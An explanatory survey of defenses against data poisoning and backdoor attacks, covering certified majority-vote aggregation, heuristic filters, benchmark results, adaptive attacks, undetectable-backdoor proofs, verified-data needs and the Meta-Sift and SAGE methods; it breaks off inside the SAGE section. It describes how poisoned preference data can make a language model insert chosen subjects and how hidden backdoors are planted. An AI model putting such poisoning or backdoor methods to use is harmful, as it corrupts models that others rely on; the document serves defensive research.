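
$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the added noise, $p$ the share of models that agree on the answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.58. Turning a single pixel of a single photo from black to white exceeds it. A clean-label attack on 1% of CIFAR-10 alters 500 images and almost certainly exceeds it too, so the method's good results against such attacks are tested coverage. Raising the noise raises the limit, but clean accuracy fell from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

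### Why a heuristic covers few attacks

Researchers call a defense without a proof a heuristic. Most heuristics rely on the fact that poisoned examples must differ from clean ones in some way, since otherwise, as Cinà and colleagues explain, they would have no effect on training. The difference can be in their pixels, their features, how fast the network learns them, or how the finished model responds to them. Each heuristic checks for one of these differences and misses attacks that don't produce it. Spectral signatures works only if the poisons form a separate group in the features, anti-backdoor learning only if the network learns the backdoor early, and STRIP only if the trigger still works after blending.

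Anti-backdoor learning requires the loss to fall faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and even a very simple attack can fail to produce this difference. Wu and colleagues tracked both losses during training and usually saw the poisoned loss fall faster. The exception was BadNets, the standard attack with a small visible patch. In some settings the network learned those poisons more slowly than the clean images, although the backdoor worked well in the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random alterations developers routinely make to training images disturb such a small patch.

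One kind of check can also easily catch an attack that another misses. For example, Abad and colleagues note that WaNet warps an image too slightly for people to notice but leaves a trace in the features. Adap-Blend does the reverse, and Grond, a newer attack, hides in all three of the image, the features and the parameters. Only nine of the 183 papers Abad and colleagues surveyed measured how well the attacks were hidden.

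A defender could run several heuristics together to check for more traces, but their false positives add up. Two filters that each delete 15% of the clean images, as spectral signatures does on CIFAR-10, could together delete nearly 30%.

### The attacks that researchers have tested

In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues matched each defense with the attacks its designers had tested it against. They counted around fifty defenses tested on patch triggers, such as the yellow sticker, and eleven tested on semantic triggers, which are natural-looking features such as sunglasses or a smile. Two defenses appear twice among the eleven, leaving nine different methods. The table below counts each defense in their matrix once.

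| Attack | Defenses tested on it |
|---|---|
| Backdoor with a patch trigger | 49 |
| Backdoor with a trigger spread over the image or adapted to it | 20 |
| Backdoor with a semantic trigger | 9 |
| Backdoor with a patch trigger and optimized poisons | 1 |
| Targeted, optimized, labels altered | 1 |
| Targeted, optimized, clean labels | 5 |
| Indiscriminate, flipped labels | 10 |
| Indiscriminate, optimized, labels altered | 6 |
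| Indiscriminate, optimized, clean labels | 0 |

In an optimized attack, the attacker computes the poisons by working through their effect on the trained model. Cinà and colleagues use "optimized targeted" for attacks with altered labels, and they mention only one defense against these in their text. They mention five against the clean-label version, including a forensic tool that identifies the poisons after an attack.

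Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defenses against more than one kind of trigger. Clipping gradients and adding noise is one of the few methods they had tested against attacks with different goals.

A gap in the matrix means nobody had published a test of that defense against that attack. Some gaps may be easy to fill. Cinà and colleagues think certain input screens could also catch targeted attacks, because these attacks make the model behave implausibly around the chosen input. Other gaps are permanent. For example, trigger reconstruction cannot work against attacks that have no trigger.

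### What happens on harder datasets

The survey by Abad and colleagues covers backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025. Most act on the trained model. Defenses that act before training and those that combine stages are rare (less than 5%), and under 1% cover every stage.

Most of the tests in these papers are easy. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Only about 5% of the papers report running time, so readers usually can't tell whether a defense would be practical on a larger dataset.

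Abad and colleagues then ran their own comparison of defenses. They report testing 15 in parts of their paper, but they list 16. They used five attacks, four network designs, poison rates from 0.5% to 20%, and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They ran over 3,000 experiments, including some with no poison.

Several defenses did well on MNIST. The best was PDB, which plants its own backdoor to override the attacker's. It kept clean accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate under 10%. On CIFAR-100, the best overall was NAD, which fine-tunes the model with guidance from a second, cleaned copy. On convolutional networks, NAD left an attack success rate of about 25%, with clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

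Metasift, which searches the training data for a subset likely to be clean, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K. It reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. Every other defense left the backdoor working, ruined the model, or failed to finish. Some runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

But Metasift was among the worst defenses on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell to about 12% even when the data contained no poison. Since it succeeded on the hardest dataset and failed on this easier one, its settings probably suit only the former. Abad and colleagues used every defense's default settings and acknowledge that this may underestimate several of them. But a developer facing an unknown attack would also struggle to choose better settings, since they have no attack success rate to tune against.

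The results also depended on the network and the attack. Trap and Replace, which lures the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part, reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% in one convolutional network but only to 51% in a vision transformer, a newer design. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it reduced the success rate to 22% with clean accuracy of 53%, one of the better results. Defenses that reduced the rate further did so by lowering clean accuracy to single digits. A defense could also work against hard attacks but fail against easy ones, as Compatibility Clustering did against BadNets, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

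Across ten repetitions of one experiment, attack success rates varied widely for more than half the defenses, so a single published success can be partly luck.

### Differences between attacks and poison rates

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorBench, has 12 attacks and 16 defenses in its main evaluation. With four datasets, four networks and five poison rates, it includes 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense. To compare them, Wu and colleagues combine the drop in attack success rate, $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$, with the drop in clean accuracy, $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$:

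$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94. One that removes the backdoor completely but cuts clean accuracy from 93% to 10% scores only 0.56.

Most defenses score high against BadNets. Most scores against Blended, another 2017 attack, were low on all four datasets. A defense tested only on BadNets has therefore passed one of the easiest tests available. Scores also fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four, consistent with Abad and colleagues' results on ImageNet-1K.

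Stopping a trigger from producing the attacker's label doesn't always restore the correct one. For example, if an attack made the model classify a dog with a sticker as a parrot, the model may classify it as a cat after a successful defense. Wu and colleagues measured how often the model labeled triggered images correctly, and found that recovery was worst on datasets with many classes.

A filter such as spectral signatures that works at a high poison rate will usually work at a lower one too, because it misses fewer poisons when there are fewer in the data. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the average attack success rate after filtering with spectral signatures rose from 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%.

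Other defenses can work worse when less of the data is poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. All 500 images the method isolated were poisoned when the attack poisoned 10% of the dataset, but none were at 5%, because the losses on clean and poisoned images were too similar for the method to separate them. Repairs based on fine-tuning are also weaker at middling poison rates, so a test at 10% can overstate how well a defense works against an attacker who poisons less data.

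### Adaptive attacks

Most of these tests use standard attacks that take no account of the defense. Defenses do much worse when the attacker prepares for them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang got indiscriminate attacks past outlier filters by making the poisoned examples look less unusual. Cinà and colleagues list two defenses that this work broke, including one that the same three researchers had proposed.

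Cinà and colleagues also list three adaptive attacks on backdoor defenses. All three broke Neural Cleanse, and together they broke five other defenses, including spectral signatures and STRIP. They made triggered and clean examples harder for the defense to tell apart, for instance by making them more similar inside the network. Qi and colleagues' later attacks on spectral signatures and SPECTRE worked in the same general way.

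Cinà and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks tend to target the same few well-known defenses. A less famous defense with no published break may never have faced a determined attacker. Abad and colleagues find that about 58% of papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although their introduction says researchers almost never test defenses against one. These attackers are usually the defense's own designers, who have little incentive to try hard.

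### Deriving a certificate from a majority vote

A certificate holds no matter what the attacker knows about the defense. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, derived one by limiting how many models a single training example can influence.

1. Compute a number from each training example, for instance the sum of an image's pixel values. Divide by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ separate parts.
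2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. For a new input, let each model vote for a class. The class with the most votes is the answer, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in turn, an attacker could insert one at the start and shift all the others into different parts.

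Inserting or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class $c$ to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class, the answer stays the same for any number of insertions and removals up to

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

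The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the other class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photo, with 160 votes for "dog", 60 for "parrot" and 30 for other classes. An attacker who moves 50 votes from dog to parrot produces a tie at 110. The certificate is 50 insertions or removals if dog wins ties, and 49 if parrot does.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The model that loses the original and the model that receives the altered version can then both change their votes, so the certificate covers only 25 altered examples, or 24 if parrot wins ties.

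The certificate holds for any inserted image and label, with or without a trigger, so it covers indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. For a backdoor attack, the relevant vote is on the dog photo with the sticker on it. If "dog" also wins that vote by 160 to 60, no set of 49 inserted examples could have changed the answer.

The defender can compute the certificate from models trained on data that may already be poisoned. The certificate covers every dataset within the stated distance, which includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more changes than that. It then guarantees that the prediction matches the one the same procedure would have made on clean data. That prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified against a given number of changes.

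### Published certificates and what they cost

Levine and Feizi measured how many insertions or removals they could certify for at least half of the test images:

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Certified changes for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
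| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a defender would like to have many. But with 250 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on only about 200 images and is right just 35% of the time. This scatters the votes and shrinks the gap between the top two classes, so a typical CIFAR-10 image gets a much narrower margin than 160 votes to 60.

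The guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers nine changes, which is 0.018% of the training set and enough for only four altered images. Most backdoor experiments poison at least 1%, or 500 images, so the guarantee is far too small for them. It also lowers clean accuracy to 70%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The tradeoff is much better on handwritten digits, because a model can learn that task from very few examples.

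Training takes little extra computation, but every prediction needs a pass through all the models. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) reduced the computation for both by making each network narrower as the number of models grew. On a small-image version of ImageNet, training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model, but classifying the test set still took about six to eight times as long.

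The larger drawback was lost accuracy, which fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three models combined and 18.3% with sixteen. Three models can certify robustness to at most one insertion, so gaining that guarantee lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points.

Splitting the training data among several models reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as right if the true class was among the top 100 of 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 models. They suggest estimating how many training examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number to get the approximate maximum number of models.

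### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. Real attacks usually need more, so voting can help even when the attacker exceeds the certified limit. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor whose trigger was a single black pixel. Their certificate can cover at most eight insertions, but with 1,281 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 67% of the time against a single model and 0.35% of the time against 16 models voting together.

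Splitting the data leaves the poison rate in each part about the same, but each model trains on only about 80 poisons instead of 1,281, which is too few for this trigger. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisons in language models. A stronger trigger needs fewer poisons. With a 16-by-16-pixel patch, 32 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% with one model and 23% with sixteen, but 384 poisoned images succeeded at least 97% of the time in both cases.

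Voting can also protect models that generate text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that inserts a chosen subject into a language model's answers by poisoning 10% of its preference data, the examples of better and worse answers used to adjust a model after pretraining. With little randomness in the output, the attack inserted "Starbucks" 24% of the time with one model and 1.6% of the time with 20 models voting on each token. For "Trump", the rates were 36% and 1.5%. Like the image results, these rates were measured in tests and are not guaranteed.

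### Larger certificates and different limits

A defender can certify much more if the attacker can only change labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for label attacks learns image features from the whole dataset without using the labels, then gives each model the labels from its own part of the data. Because the assignment to parts ignores labels, a flipped label can change only one model's vote. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the variant certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels and kept 89% clean accuracy. Because the features come from all the images, the guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can alter or add even one image.

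Other researchers have tried to get larger certificates from the same models or data. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* introduced Finite Aggregation, which splits the data into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them, so that models share pieces. A poisoned example reaches several models, but the larger number of models more than offsets this.

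*Run-Off Election* (2023) instead adds a second round of voting, in which every model votes between the top two classes from the first round. In the earlier example, the 30 models that voted for neither dog nor parrot must now vote for one of them. If 20 of them vote for dog, the result becomes 180 to 70 and the gap grows from 100 to 110. The certificate must also account for an attacker who changes which two classes reach the second round.

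*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers only changes to labels, and it drops the assumption that one poisoned example always changes a vote. For very wide networks, it computes how many flipped labels each model can withstand. If changing one model's vote takes five flips, the attacker has to use all five on that model. The method gives stronger guarantees with a few robust models than with very many weak ones.

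There may be a limit to how many poisons any such method can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisons. If 1,000 images were enough for CIFAR-10, the limit would be about 50 poisons, up to a constant factor. The conjecture has been proved in several special cases. If it holds generally, majority voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the models use the most data-efficient learner. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

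A defense can also cover attacks up to a certain duration instead of a certain number of poisons. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) trains each model on data from a different period. Suppose 25 models, each trained on one month of data, vote 18 to 7. An attacker who was active for five months can change at most five votes, which leaves 13 to 12, so the answer stays the same however many examples the attacker added. The same reasoning covers an attacker who began no more than five months ago. This approach suits web data, where adding thousands of poisons may be almost as easy as adding ten. It requires reliable dates, since an attacker who can backdate examples can poison every model's data.

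All these methods need data that the defender can split, which is a problem for networks that learn from graphs, such as a map of which papers cite which. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that naively splitting the links into more than about 30 parts made the ensemble less accurate than a model that ignores the links. Its improved method recovered much of the lost accuracy. On smaller datasets, though, it could guarantee almost nothing against an attacker able to change both labels and links, even if the attacker made only one change.

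*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) certifies ordinary training without splitting the data, but states that voting methods work with larger models than its own method does.

### Limits on any general defense

Certificates avoid having to detect poison by assuming a limit on the amount of poisoned data. A method that detects every backdoor would need some other assumption. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without information about how natural data is structured.

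Suppose every photo in a dataset that shows a metal leg ring has the label "parrot". The photos may have come from a zoo that rings its parrots, or an attacker may have added the rings. The training data and the model could be identical in both cases, so no algorithm given only those can tell the cases apart. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector depends on an assumption, stated or not. For their own detector, they assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which an attacker could try to violate with a weaker trigger.

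Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a different limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker controls the training, like a company that trains models for others. In their first construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model gives the attacker's answer when the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

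This result requires only that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if and only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. A weakness in one signature scheme would not refute it, because the attacker could use another.

Inspecting the parameters could reveal a signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can see the whole model and its training data. It works for a simpler type of model, built on random features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that it is hard to distinguish data with a faint hidden periodic pattern from pure noise, a problem called continuous learning with errors. A fast algorithm for this problem would break the second construction but not the first.

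Both assumptions are unproven, but neither proof needs the underlying problem to take exponential time. It is enough that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

These results don't rule out every defense, because they concern an attacker who controls training. They don't apply to a developer who trains on poisoned data using an algorithm and random numbers the attacker hasn't tampered with. Cinà and colleagues note that the theoretical work depends on rigid assumptions, and that Manoj and Blum proved backdoors can't exist for some natural learning problems.

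A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for certain tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In a simple case, the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so $f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random, queries the model at $x + r$ and at $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives $x$. If it is accurate on nearly all random inputs, both queries probably avoid the backdoor, and the defender gets the right answer without learning whether the model had a backdoor.

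The proof requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function, and no comparable structure is known for tasks like telling dogs from parrots. Repairs such as fine-pruning also work without detecting an attack and apply to ordinary image classifiers, but they have no proof.

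## How much verified clean data a defense needs

Fine-pruning and many other defenses need some "clean data", a term that papers use for several different requirements.

| What the defender trusts | Defenses that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Some inputs contain no trigger (labels not needed) | STRIP's blending, the pruning step of fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse's trigger search |
| Some inputs contain no poison and have correct labels | Repairs by fine-tuning, reject on negative impact |
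| Every label in the training set is correct | Deep k-NN |
| Some examples are known to be poisoned | Machine unlearning, SAGE |

Inputs without triggers are the easiest clean data to get. A developer worried that yellow stickers are a trigger can photograph some dogs and parrots without stickers, and doesn't have to label the photos. Fine-tuning also requires a correct label for each photo. Labeling dogs and parrots is easy, but an expert would have to label medical scans.

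Deep k-NN needs no verified clean data. It removes any training example whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbors in a network's feature space. In a feature-collision attack, a parrot photo altered to have features like a dog's has mostly neighbors labeled "dog", so the filter removes it. But the filter relies on the neighbors' labels, so it has no advantage against an attacker who alters labels.

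Known poisons usually come from an investigation after an attack, so a defender may not have any when they are first needed.

### From no examples to 20% of the training set

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) collected the amounts of clean data that several defenses assume. MW-Net, which learns how much weight to give each training example, and a detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies need relatively little. MNTD, which learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and I-BAU, which repairs backdoored models, need more.

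| Verified examples | Share of the training set | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning, channel-Lipschitz pruning |
| 22 | 0.04% of CIFAR-10 | SAGE |
| 100 | 0.2% of CIFAR-10 | Frequency detector, MW-Net |
| 1,000 | 2% to 3% of a digit or traffic-sign dataset | MNTD, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU |
| 10,000 | 20% of CIFAR-10 | De-Pois |

These are the sizes researchers used, which may be larger than the defenses need. At one minute per image, checking 10,000 images would take about 167 hours, and checking 22 would take less than half an hour.

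*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) needs so many verified examples because it learns what clean data looks like from them alone. It trains an image generator on them and uses it to produce enough synthetic examples to match the size of the training set. It then trains a second network to score how closely an example resembles this enlarged clean set. On CIFAR-10, the clean scores averaged −0.573 with a standard deviation of 0.211. The filter removes any example scoring more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, which on CIFAR-10 means below −0.986.

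In return for verified clean data, De-Pois makes few assumptions about the attack. It detected poisons from four types of attack, including targeted clean-label poisoning, label-flipping and an attack on models that predict house prices, with average accuracy above 0.9. Han and colleagues say that its accuracy falls to about 0.7 when only 0.5% of the data, or 250 CIFAR-10 images, is verified.

### Why a clean reference helps

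An outlier filter needs a standard of what normal data looks like. If it learns that standard from the suspect data, the attacker can influence it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters for linear classifiers with two classes. Their filter removes examples that are too far from the center of their class, meaning the average of its examples. For an example $x$ with label $y$, let $\mu_y$ be the center of its own class and $\mu_{-y}$ the center of the other. The filter keeps $x$ if

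$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y \quad\text{and}\quad \lvert \langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle \rvert \le s_y,$$

where $r_y$ and $s_y$ are thresholds. The first condition keeps examples inside a sphere around the center. The second looks only at the position along the line between the two centers, and keeps a slab on either side of the class's own center.

One study compared a filter that knows the true centers with one that estimates them from the poisoned data. The attacker knew the filter and all the clean data, and added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

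| Task | Error without poison | Error with true centers | Error with estimated centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the digit 1 from 7 | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Telling dogs from fish | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |

For the filter with true centers, the approximate upper limits on the error that any attack could cause were 7% for digits and 10% for dogs and fish. Calculating these limits requires the clean data, so the method is useful for testing a filter's design but can't certify a model trained on suspect data.

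An example in two dimensions shows how poisons can get past the second filter. Suppose class A has 500 clean examples centered at $(-1, 0)$ and class B has 500 centered at $(1, 0)$. The attacker adds 300 examples at $(2, 2.65)$ with the label A. Measured along the line between the true centers, the poisons are 3 units from A's center, beyond B's center, so any reasonable slab excludes them. But if the filter estimates the centers from the poisoned data, the poisons shift A's center to about $(0.13, 0.99)$. Measured along the new line between the centers, the poisons are level with A's center, so the slab keeps them however narrow it is. Their straight-line distance from A's center also falls from 4 to 2.5, so they are more likely to fit inside the sphere.

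A defender doesn't know the true centers but can estimate them from verified examples. The estimates will be imprecise if there are few examples, but the attacker can't move them.

Filtering with the true centers does not always work, however. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centers. Each review had 89,527 possible word features, most of them irrelevant to whether the review was positive, so the attacker could do a lot of damage while keeping the poison close to the center. A follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), got past several common anomaly detectors with 3% poison. The error rose from 12% to 29% on the film reviews and from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset.

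### Using trusted examples to choose between answers

Verified examples can also help when most of the data is poisoned. Suppose a dataset of measurements forms four equal groups with different averages, and an attacker invented three of the groups. No algorithm can tell from the data alone which group is real. But an algorithm can return all four averages, and a single verified measurement will probably be enough to pick the right one.

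*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduces the semi-verified model, in which the defender has $n$ data points, of which an unknown share $\alpha$ is genuine and the rest can be anything, plus $k$ verified points. An algorithm first uses the untrusted data to produce a list of $m$ candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. The defender then needs only about $\log m$ verified points to choose from the list, because each extra point reduces by a constant factor the chance that a wrong candidate fits better than the right one.

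The relationship also works in reverse. If a problem can be solved with $k$ verified points, a defender with none can draw random sets of $k$ points from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each set. After about $(1/\alpha)^k$ draws, at least one set is likely to be all genuine. With a quarter of the data genuine and $k = 3$, this takes about 64 draws and produces as many candidate answers.

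Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives each data point its own copy of the model's parameters and requires all the copies to stay within a small region. It removes outliers, which are the points that force the region to expand. The small region that remains contains a good answer, and for some problems, one verified point is enough to find it.

These guarantees work well for estimating averages but are almost uninformative for classifiers. For a linear classifier, they limit the loss to a constant divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. A model that assigns equal probability to both classes for every input has a loss of only 0.69, so Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous".

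To estimate the average of $d$ features from verified data alone, a defender needs a number of points that grows with $d$. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of verified points needn't grow with $d$ if the defender also has enough untrusted data and the genuine data follows a normal distribution with known spread. On the order of $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^4$ verified points are then enough to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$. But the required amount of untrusted data grows exponentially with the length of the candidate list, so the method is impractical unless $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are fairly large.

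### When the verified set contains poison

All of these results assume that the verified set is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defenses perform when it isn't.

| Defense | Result with a clean set | Poisoned examples added to the set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Catches 99.95% of poisons | 1 of 100 | Catches 3% |
| MNTD | Detection score of 0.999 (0.5 is chance) | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 0.63 |
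| I-BAU | Attack success rate of 13% | 8 of 1,000 | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate of 19% | 30 of 1,000 | 63% |
| MW-Net | Clean accuracy of 91% | 20 of 100 | 82% |

Zeng and colleagues summarize this as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison, but that is true only of I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse's result is for 3%. MW-Net was much less affected. With 20% of its reference set mislabeled, it was still 12 percentage points more accurate than a model with no defense.

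Checking images by hand can leave many poisons in the data. Zeng and colleagues created 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and hired 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies to inspect them, three per set. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when the attack altered only labels, 11% when it altered both images and labels, and over 86% when it altered only images. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Someone who flagged 9% of the images at random would miss 91% of the poisons, so inspection was hardly better than chance against image-only attacks.

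If a clean-label attacker has poisoned 1% of a dataset, these error rates mean that about nine of every 1,000 images that pass inspection would still be poisoned. Inspection is much better at catching altered labels, but may still not be good enough. If 5% of the images have both a trigger and a wrong label, about six of every 1,000 that pass inspection would be poisoned, which is close to the eight that made I-BAU fail.

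The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. People might do better with larger photos, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing this.

Existing automated methods were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues used five of them to select the 100 images most likely to be clean from a class that contained poison. Of the 100 images with the lowest spectral-signature scores, between 76 and 94 were clean, depending on the attack. Another method, which measures distance from a reconstructed class center, selected 100 images that were all poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was poisoned.

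### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, finds a reference set without any verified examples. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data. A model trained on clean photos will classify a stickered dog as a dog, so it has a high loss if the label says "parrot". If some stickered dogs are in its training data, it learns the sticker and its loss on the others is low. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the division of the dataset $D$ that makes a model trained on one part, $B$, do as badly as possible on the rest:

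$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^{\star}(B), z), \qquad \theta^{\star}(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z).$$

$B$ must contain at least half the data and the same number of examples from each class. Without the size requirement, the method could put the poison in $B$ and the clean data outside it, since a model trained on poison would also do badly on clean examples.

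Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in $B$. A network with 100 nodes sets the weight based on the example's loss.

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the data once more in batches. For each batch, take a trial training step using the current weights.
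3. Adjust the small network so that the classifier produced by the trial step has a higher loss on the examples with low weights.
4. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new weights. Then move on to the next batch.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds to get five pairs of classifier and weighting network.
6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, and have each pair assign it a weight.
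7. Average the five weights and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

Meta-Sift limits the computation in the third step by using gradients from only some of the classifier's last layers. The whole process takes about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,411 seconds for the ordinary training run that three of the older methods require.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 poison-free images under each of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It did equally well against the attacks tested on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Averaging over several pairs and randomly changing the images both helped. In one test, a single pair could select 1,550 images before the first poisoned one, and five pairs could select 5,170. Without the random changes, the number was only 280.

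The selected images worked about as well as a truly clean set in defenses against BadNets:

| Defense | Truly clean set | Set chosen at random | Set chosen by Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poisons caught | 89% | 45% | 89% |
| MNTD, detection score | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.995 |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success rate | 19% | 63% | 16% |
| I-BAU, attack success rate | 13% | 97% | 11% |

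A defense that requires 1,000 verified examples can sometimes run with none, but the defender must then assume that poisons are a minority in every class. Meta-Sift still selected a clean set when 40% of the affected data was poisoned, but at 50%, about 12% to 32% of the images it selected were poisoned. An attacker could poison half of a small class without controlling much of the dataset.

The method can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train an accurate model. Its performance may also depend on the dataset and settings. In Abad and colleagues' comparison, where it is called Metasift, it did well on ImageNet-1K but ruined models trained on CIFAR-100.

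Zeng and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, which add noise to the poisons so that they look clean to a model trained on clean data or to previously trained weighting networks. Meta-Sift still selected no poisons when they ran it again on the altered dataset. But the noise weakened some of the attacks. The success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, fell from 100% to less than 10%. The BadNets backdoor still worked about 90% of the time, so it was a more meaningful test.

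### SAGE

Han and colleagues' SAGE uses verified examples of poison as well as clean ones. A known poison indicates what the attacker's other poisons may look like, whereas comparison with clean examples can reveal only that an example is unusual. The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. In each training step, the extractor predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others whose labels are given. This teaches it to give images of the same class similar features. The defender can then reuse it on other datasets without further training.

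To judge a training image $i$, SAGE takes a vote among the verified images $G$, in which more similar images count for more:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

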